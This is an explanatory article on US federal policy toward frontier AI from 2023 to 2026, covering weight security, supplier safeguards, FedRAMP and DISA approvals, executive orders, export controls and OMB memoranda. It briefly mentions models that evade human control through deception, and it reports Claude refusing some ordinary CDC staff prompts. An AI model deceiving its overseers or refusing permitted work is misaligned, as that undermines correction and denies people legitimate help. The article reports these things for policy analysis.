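# Frontier AI, national security and the US federal government's adoption of AI

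## Background: frontier models, their safeguards and how US agencies buy them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. These models learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and produce answers, computer code or plans on request. With access to other software tools, they can also carry out tasks with little or no human direction. Since 2023 the US government has sought to keep the most dangerous abilities of frontier models away from foreign rivals and criminals, and to have its own agencies adopt the models quickly and widely. Officials give national security as the reason for both aims.

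The models called "frontier" soon change as better ones are released. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a narrower official category, "covered frontier models", for those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

### Weights, distillation and access

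Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good enough. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model without help from the company that made it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the full model and can run it on suitable chips without an account or the developer's permission. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove any refusals the developer built in, and nobody can recall it.

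Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in to its developer's systems. Someone with an ordinary account asks the model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. They must already have a decent model to train. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Access to a model gives a customer less than a copy of its weights would. The customer sends prompts and receives answers, while the weights stay on a server run by the maker or a cloud company, and the maker can normally close the account. But a customer can use that access for distillation, which means training another model on the answers, and to the maker this can look much like heavy ordinary use. Better security for the weights does not prevent it. Checking who customers are and watching for unusual patterns of prompts may help.

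Government use complicates this because the maker may hand the model over. The clearest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025, here called the Pentagon). The suit followed a dispute early that year over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for anything the law allows. The court found that Anthropic has no control over the model once it supplies it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down, so it lacks a maker's ordinary remedy against a customer it distrusts, which is to close the account. A deployed model also does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which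 the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

### What people mean by "safeguards"

Officials and companies use the word "safeguards" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Agency rules are the safeguards the government places on its own use of AI, such as testing, impact assessment and human review. The main rules for civilian work come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. If an agency cannot reduce the risks of such a system, it must stop using it.

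Supplier limits are the maker's own restrictions on what a model will do or what customers may do with it. Security measures use encryption, staff vetting and control over who can copy files to protect the weights and servers from thieves. They do not restrict what an authorized user may ask, so an agency can consistently want heavy security around a model and no supplier limits on its own use of it.

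Supplier limits come in layers. The district court described three layers in the commercial version of Claude. Some of these also exist in Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic makes for national security users and that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

- **Training.** Anthropic uses techniques known as alignment to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Whatever the training instills sits in the weights, so it travels with the model onto any network.
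- **Real-time monitoring.** In the commercial product, safeguards outside the model watch for activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or affect how the model behaves.
- **Usage policy.** This is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one: it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

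Monitoring and the usage policy are therefore the two layers that clearly worked differently in Claude Gov. The monitor could not intervene, so the policy's remaining bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Claude Gov models are probably also trained somewhat differently from the general commercial models. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the court attributed to the agency using the general commercial model instead of a tailored Claude Gov one. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

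Most of these facts come from declarations filed by Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere with a deployed model. The government did not rebut them, though, so they are fairly solid. They cover only Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google may have arranged things differently.

### From contract to working system

Before its staff can use a model, an agency must have a contract and establish that the system is secure enough for the data they will enter.

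Agencies sometimes contract directly with a model's maker. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Other deals cover the whole government. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement with Anthropic to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches. Agencies also often get models through another company. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partner platforms, and defense contractors build Claude into their own products. In these cases the partner agrees to the usage policy, so the maker and the agency can end up disputing terms in a contract that only one of them signed.

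Agencies usually buy models as cloud services, for which the security check starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011. Until this year, a service held a FedRAMP "authorization" at a Low, Moderate or High level. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces "authorization" with "certification" and the levels with classes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class B corresponds to the old Low level, C to Moderate and D to High. Class A is a transitional class for providers that plan to move to a higher one. Certifications under the older method stay valid until at least the end of 2028.

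FedRAMP says the name changed because too many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that an authorization meant the whole government had accepted a service's risks. Each agency still has to decide for itself whether to let a system run, and this separate approval is called an authorization to operate.

A Class D provider has 15 minutes to make its first report of a serious breach of federal data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, while a Class A or B provider has one business day for a minor breach.

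In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a supplier must show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The supplier must also have a place on GSA's main contract schedule and guarantee that nothing a model learns from customer data leaves the customer's environment without permission. These requirements concern a cloud service's security and its market, while the agency rules cover whether the model gives accurate answers or suits a particular decision.

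The Pentagon adds a scale of its own. The Defense Information Systems Agency sets it out in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which sorts information into four impact levels:

| Impact level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material such as personnel records |
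| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

That was the wording in January 2025. A July 2025 revision reserved level 5 for systems with a formal national security designation, according to *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026), a white paper by the security vendor Armis.

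From level 4 up, the people who administer the service must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", and the data must stay in places under US jurisdiction. Level 6 work can run only in clouds that are dedicated to the government and either isolated from other networks or connected to Secret ones. Missions above Secret follow other policies. Here too, two approvals are needed. The first, which DISA calls a provisional authorization, confirms that a cloud service meets the standard for a given level. The official who runs the program must then obtain an authority to operate for each system.

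Claude received authorization at FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Anthropic also holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. The vetting took 18 months.

### Civilian and national security systems

Much depends on whether a model runs inside a national security system. Congress defined these systems by their function, not by the department that owns them. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security covers systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for cryptologic work related to national security, for command and control of military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, and systems always protected by procedures for classified information. Routine administrative software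 for payroll, finance, logistics or personnel does not count as critical to a mission.

A section of the U.S. Code (2018) exempts national security systems from most of the information security powers of OMB's director and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Vought likewise excluded AI used as a component of a national security system from the 2025 memorandum, and referred agencies instead to Pentagon and intelligence policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The same model is therefore subject to OMB's rules when an Army office uses it to answer payroll questions, but not when an intelligence unit runs it inside a national security system.

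### The legal force of the rules

Much of US policy on federal AI consists of instructions from the president or the president's staff, which a successor can quickly undo. Statutes, which rank below only the Constitution, bind the president as well as the agencies, and only Congress can repeal them.

An executive order has the force of law only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Kevin Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can nullify one that depends on delegated power.

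A presidential memorandum is legally no weaker than an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settled this for the executive branch in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), which concluded that a directive's substance determines its effect, whatever its title. Neither kind lapses when a new president takes office. They differ in how they are published. The law requires most executive orders to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Richards cites a scholar who argues that a president can avoid this by calling the document something else. That makes the memorandum convenient for secret matters, although presidents publish many of them, including the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which deals with AI in national security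 systems.

An OMB memorandum ranks lower. It is an instruction from the budget office to agencies, and its authority comes from the president or a statute. Vought issued the 2025 memorandum because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required one, and a single sentence in it rescinded its 2024 predecessor. The 2025 memorandum governs only how agencies use AI and creates no rights for the public. Executive Order 14409 contains a similar disclaimer, so a person or company with a grievance usually has to sue under a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging agency decisions, does not apply directly to the president's own actions, but courts can still review what agencies do to carry them out.

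This leaves open two questions behind the events of 2023 to 2026. One is what justifies guarding frontier models. Fear of weight theft is a good reason for companies to tighten security, but it does not by itself justify keeping a model from paying customers. The government needs a further argument for that, based on what people could do or copy with access alone.

The other question is who may limit the government's own use of a model: the agency, the supplier, Congress or the courts. This is hardest to settle for national security systems, because OMB's rules do not cover them and a supplier like Anthropic cannot enforce its terms by technical means. The remaining limits are the Pentagon's own policy, laws that Congress mostly wrote before such models existed, and any restrictions the supplier negotiated into the contract.

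## 2023 to January 2025: frontier AI treated as a national asset, with rules for agencies

President Joe Biden's administration gave the first US answers to both questions. Between October 2023 and January 2025, it made developers report on their largest models, directed intelligence agencies to address foreign spying on AI companies, and tried to control the export of model weights. It also wrote separate rules for agencies' use of AI in civilian work and in national security systems. Congress passed no new law for any of this. The administration relied on presidential authority and existing statutes, so Biden's successor could undo most of it quickly.

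### What developers had to report

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Much of it covered matters other than security, such as visas, hiring and the labeling of synthetic images. The security provisions centered on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially weights) that could pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were models that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if its maker had added safeguards against misuse.

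The Secretary of Commerce was to make companies developing these models report regularly on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until Commerce chose better criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that capacity would take about eleven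 and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and longer in practice.

Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his legal authority. This 1950 statute gives presidents some power over industry for national defense, and he made limited use of it. Companies had to describe their security measures and send the government their test results, but the order set no minimum security standard. They did not need permission to train or release a model, even if its tests went badly.

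The order also took a cautious approach to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. It cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back.

### Memorandum 25 and the argument from keeping a lead

The order gave officials 270 days to propose a separate memorandum on AI in national security. Biden signed that document, National Security Memorandum 25, on October 24, 2024. It contains the administration's fullest case for treating frontier AI as a national asset.

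Private companies had made most of the recent progress in AI, and American companies were ahead. But the White House warned that competitors had made AI a top strategic priority and might soon spend more than US developers could match without government help. It argued that losing the lead would harm American security directly, and would also weaken safety, human rights and democratic norms elsewhere because the United States would have less say in how the world used the technology. It concluded that the government had to help American developers stay ahead and put their models to work with "responsible speed", since the military would gain little from models that stayed in company laboratories.

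This reasoning appealed to people who usually worry about overregulation. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake*, took the memorandum as a sign that the administration understood the danger of losing a global AI race.

The argument is most convincing on theft. A rival that steals a finished model gets it for almost nothing, while the developer that spent a fortune to make it gains nothing in return. The case for withholding models from paying foreign customers is weaker, because sales fund further research and make other countries dependent on American suppliers. The memorandum also did not specify how large a lead the country needed, or how officials would know they were losing it. It ordered an economic assessment of America's competitive advantage, which suggests that the White House did not yet have a good measure.

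Some of the measures that followed conflicted with each other. The memorandum made it a national security priority to bring highly skilled foreigners into the American AI industry, on the grounds that the industry owed much of its success to immigrants. It also listed research collaborations and insiders among the routes foreign states had used to acquire American science. Vetting can reduce this conflict but can't eliminate it for a company that recruits worldwide.

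**Counterintelligence.** The White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to acquire American AI advances and use them for their own security purposes. Its memorandum gave National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to US intelligence priorities that would help agencies better spot threats to AI developers and chipmakers. The director also had 180 days to list the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise critical points in the AI supply chain. The government committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or "critical technical artifacts", meaning information, such as model weights, that would greatly lower the cost of recreating or using a model.

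The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) became developers' main contact for testing. It had 180 days to seek pre-release access to at least two frontier models and test whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. The National Security Agency would build classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would build them for nuclear and radiological threats.

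All of this testing required the companies' consent. If the institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend remedies, but the memorandum gave it no power to block a release. Each agency, rather than the institute, had to judge whether a model suited the government's own national security work.

### RAND's five security levels

Biden's order and memorandum did not specify how well a company should guard its weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, had already studied this question, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focused on weights because they contain almost everything that is expensive about a model. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had the weights could run a model for less than half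 a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

*Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal weights or aid their theft, including unpatched software, bribery, distillation and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 has also done everything in levels 1 to 3.

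| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to weights, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
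| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

RAND found that frontier developers had not fully put in place eight urgent measures, though it did not grade individual companies. The measures included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. Most of the measures were feasible within about a year. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Companies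 do not publish this information, so the guess is hard to check.

RAND concluded that level 5 could not yet be achieved because nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It said that developing the missing defenses might take five years and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts agreed fairly well about levels 1 and 2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

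The RAND study helps explain why guarding models can conflict with using them widely. The weights are safest in one isolated place, but a company that sells a model online has to connect it to the internet, and one that supplies agencies may have to install copies on their networks. Government security approvals address only part of the risk. Compliance with FedRAMP High is one of many items RAND lists for level 4.

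RAND left others to decide which models deserved this much protection. It also noted that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

### The export control on closed weights

In its last week in office, the administration moved from asking about model weights to controlling where they could be sent. On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was again 10²⁶ training operations.

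A common rule of thumb shows where that line falls:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is a count of the work done for each parameter and each token of training text. Running the text through the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

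6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the weights would fall under the control, although the two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

Exporters needed a license to send the closed weights of models above the threshold anywhere in the world, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Fewer than 20 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, got much easier terms. A "foreign direct product" provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. To run a covered model from a foreign data center, a company had to check whether it needed a license or qualified for an exception.

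Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement as a way to ensure "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology". Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes it as using the current lead of American and some allied companies as leverage. The security case for that is reasonable, since every copy of a model in a poorly guarded data center gives spies another target.

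One weakness of the rule was that its threshold measured how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Memorandum 25 had named "compounding algorithmic improvements" as a driver of AI progress. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch. However, a developer can calculate the number before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a working model and their results are often open to dispute. Officials could also have changed the threshold, and Biden's 2023 order had told Commerce to keep its own reporting criteria up to date.

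The treatment of open weights was odder. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that the control did not apply to weights that anyone could freely obtain. A company might therefore need a license to send its weights to one customer in India but not to post them online. There is little point in licensing what anyone can download, but this exemption left the riskiest kind of release uncontrolled. A control on weights also did nothing to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

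Many governments and companies had more practical objections to the rule. The list of favored partners left out Israel and NATO members such as Poland, and firms faced a new licensing system on top of an already complicated one. Under President Donald Trump, the Commerce Department itself took up these complaints, arguing that the rule would burden American companies and demote dozens of friendly countries to a second tier.

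Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication. Shortly before that date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce also promised a replacement. No company had to obtain a license under the control on model weights, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

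### Rules for civilian agencies

Biden's 2023 order both encouraged and restrained the government's own use of AI. It discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Agencies were instead to assess specific services and give staff secure access, at least for experiments and routine low-risk work. The order also told GSA to prioritize chatbots and coding tools for FedRAMP approval.

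The restraints came mainly in OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued on March 28, 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. Biden had told OMB to have each agency appoint a chief AI officer and to require minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards suggested in the order included checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people that an agency was using AI and letting them appeal to a human. Biden also asked OMB for advice on applying these safeguards to purchased AI and on independently checking vendors' claims about their products. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with the memorandum on "high-impact AI".

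### Rules for national security agencies

M-24-10 did not cover AI inside national security systems. For those systems, the White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) alongside Memorandum 25. Together, the two sets of rules were meant to cover every federal use of AI except a few activities such as basic research.

The framework banned some uses outright and classed others as "high-impact", which meant that agencies could go ahead if they followed minimum safeguards. In several areas the line between the two was fine:

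| Subject | Prohibited | High-impact, allowed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Inferring religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone | Tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
| Suspicion | Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised legal rights | Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat |
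| Immigration | Making the final decision on someone's status or entry | Significantly influencing that decision |
| Intelligence | Issuing reports based only on AI output without a sufficient warning | Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis |

Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the AI. And they could not remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

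Some of these bans added little to existing law. One, for example, barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal by any means. The framework contained no general ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and it left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's existing directive. Anthropic later set its own limits on both in its usage policy for the Pentagon.

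For a high-impact use, an agency first had to write down what the AI was for, what could go wrong and why AI would do the job better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency could not use the system. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators, make specific people accountable for decisions and keep monitoring the results. An agency that bought a commercial model and could not see the training data had to get an adequate description of the data from the supplier.

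The framework therefore made agencies responsible for setting limits, under rules from the president. It had no rule for cases where a supplier's usage policy forbade something that the government's rules allowed. The closest guidance was a line in the 2023 order encouraging agencies to negotiate "appropriate terms of service with vendors" for generative AI, which probably seemed like a routine contracting matter in 2024.

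### Would guardrails speed adoption?

Officials presented the framework as a way to get more AI into use. The administration wanted the memorandum to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI", as quoted in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* (Miller and Lennett, 2024). When national security adviser Jake Sullivan launched the memorandum at the National Defense University, he argued that officials tend to put off trying a system if they are unsure whether it is reliable or whether they may use it. Clear rules and proper testing, he argued, would remove that doubt and help agencies move faster.

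Memorandum 25 set up a working group to speed up AI purchases and make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. The memorandum also directed agencies to approve AI for national security systems more quickly. The accompanying framework required chief AI officers to find and remove barriers to responsible AI use as well as manage its risks.

Civil liberties groups objected to that combination of roles. The American Civil Liberties Union said national security agencies should not be left to police themselves, and the framework's waiver provisions partly support this criticism. A chief AI officer could waive any minimum safeguard for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to consult civil liberties staff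 or other relevant officials, but did not need their agreement. The agency's leaders and the national security adviser would hear of each waiver within days, but the public would get only a yearly count, and the framework gave nobody a right to sue.

The administration's approach is partly defensible, because agencies sometimes face emergencies, and an official who must personally sign each waiver and report it to the White House has a reason to be careful. But apart from the yearly count and any reports to Congress, every check was inside the executive branch, so little in the framework would have stopped a president who wanted fewer safeguards.

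Critics on the other side thought the rules would slow agencies and companies down. Neither the memorandum nor the framework offered evidence that guardrails speed adoption, and the administration ended before it could collect any. National security agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the minimum practices, and Biden left office three months before that deadline.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A few days later, in another order, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). He described the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation. Memorandum 25 remained in effect until he replaced it in June 2026.

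## 2025: revised rules for agencies and rapid purchasing

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out, so M-24-10, OMB's 2024 rules for civilian AI, stayed in force for another ten weeks. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, the memorandum on "high-impact AI", and issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House (2025) announcement that agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", but the new rules kept much of the old ones.

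### High-impact AI

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) divided sensitive AI into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses and set extra requirements for the rights-impacting ones. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI. The "principal basis" test barely changed, and under M-25-21 a use can meet it even if a human oversees the decision.

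Both memoranda also list uses that agencies must presume to qualify. Vought's list includes identifying criminal suspects, judging claims for benefits, assessing foreigners who want to enter the country and deciding whom the government hires or fires. The main differences are in who can make exceptions and how soon agencies had to comply:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
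| Deciding that a listed use does not qualify | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024; OMB could grant one extension of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same test, same official |
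| Reporting of waivers | To OMB within 30 days, with a public summary | Same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

The deadline was lenient. Under M-24-10, agencies should already have been following the minimum practices for four months, or have stopped using any AI that fell short, unless they had an extension or a waiver. M-25-21 gave them another year to document that they complied.

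The pilot exemption could also matter a lot, because M-25-21 does not define "limited scale and duration". The agency should let people who deal with a pilot system opt in or out "when possible", and should apply the minimum practices "where practicable". M-24-10 had exempted little more than tests under controlled conditions and evaluations of products an agency was thinking of buying.

M-25-21 kept most of the minimum practices. An agency still has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor the results, train the operators and provide human oversight. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. M-25-21 added an analysis of costs and savings, and the official who accepts the risk has to sign for it. That official can be fairly junior, since OMB wanted agencies to put such decisions at "the lowest appropriate level".

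OMB mostly cut duties toward the people affected by a decision. Under M-24-10, an agency using rights-impacting AI had to:

- tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits;
- let them choose a human alternative, where practicable;
- check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias;
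- consult the communities affected while designing and using the system.

M-25-21 reduces the last of these to an option for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate. It omits the first two and replaces the third with an instruction to consider unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment. People can still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but those who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to ask.

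*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes both the Biden and Trump memoranda as "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into working procedures. Brookings also emphasized continuity. This is a fair description for agencies' AI staff, who kept their chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments and waivers, but people challenging a decision lost more.

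The change made much less difference to national security systems, which Biden's Memorandum 25 still covered. Neither OMB memorandum applies the minimum practices to intelligence agencies.

### Data and dependence on one supplier

M-24-10's provisions on purchasing were only recommendations. One was that agencies consider contract terms to stop suppliers from training commercial products on federal data without permission. In September 2024, Biden's OMB issued a separate purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, which added requirements on managing risk and promoting competition, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-24-18 Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18.

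M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from using an agency's nonpublic inputs, or the outputs it receives, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Suppliers may collect and keep agency information only when they reasonably need it to do the work.

The memorandum also requires contract terms against "vendor lock-in", where an agency depends so heavily on one supplier that switching would cost too much. These terms can include help with moving to a new supplier, data and models in a portable form, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. A footnote suggests that agencies favor suppliers who publish uniform prices and don't offer exclusive discounts that tie customers to them.

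Contracts must also let agencies test a product regularly. An agency's independent evaluations must use data the agency has defined itself, and OMB advises keeping that data from the supplier. A developer that has seen the test questions can train a model to answer them, which would make the score a poor measure of how the model handles real work.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals and extensions after that date. It does not cover intelligence agencies or AI bought as part of a national security system. Its policy is to buy American AI as far as the law allows.

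Neither of the April memoranda addressed what happens when a supplier's usage policy forbids something the agency may lawfully do. M-25-22 does cover in detail intellectual property, prices and what happens to data when a contract ends.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The criticism was odd because the institute had no power to regulate.

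CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and remained the industry's main government contact for testing. The Department of Commerce told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Memorandum 25 had also asked the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own, which Lutnick did not include in his examples.

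Other tasks reflected the new administration's priorities. CAISI would compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in foreign AI. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, said the new name signaled a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The second view is more accurate on national security testing, since the center could still ask developers for access and test for the same kinds of danger. But Carvao is right that the administration had changed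 what it wanted the center to stand for. The center relies on voluntary cooperation, and it may find it harder to press a reluctant company when its own department talks that way about regulation.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on July 23. Most of its many recommendations name a lead department or agency but set no deadline. It treats slow adoption, especially by large organizations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, rather than a shortage of good models.

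The plan recommended requiring civilian agencies to provide, as far as practicable, access to frontier language models and training for all employees whose work could benefit from them. GSA would manage a "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency easily choose among several models and adapt them to its needs. Agencies would also lend each other AI specialists and share tools that worked.

The Pentagon would list the workflows that AI could automate and permanently switch each one to AI as soon as practicable after automation succeeded. It would also build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which would matter if a war began while commercial customers were using most of the chips.

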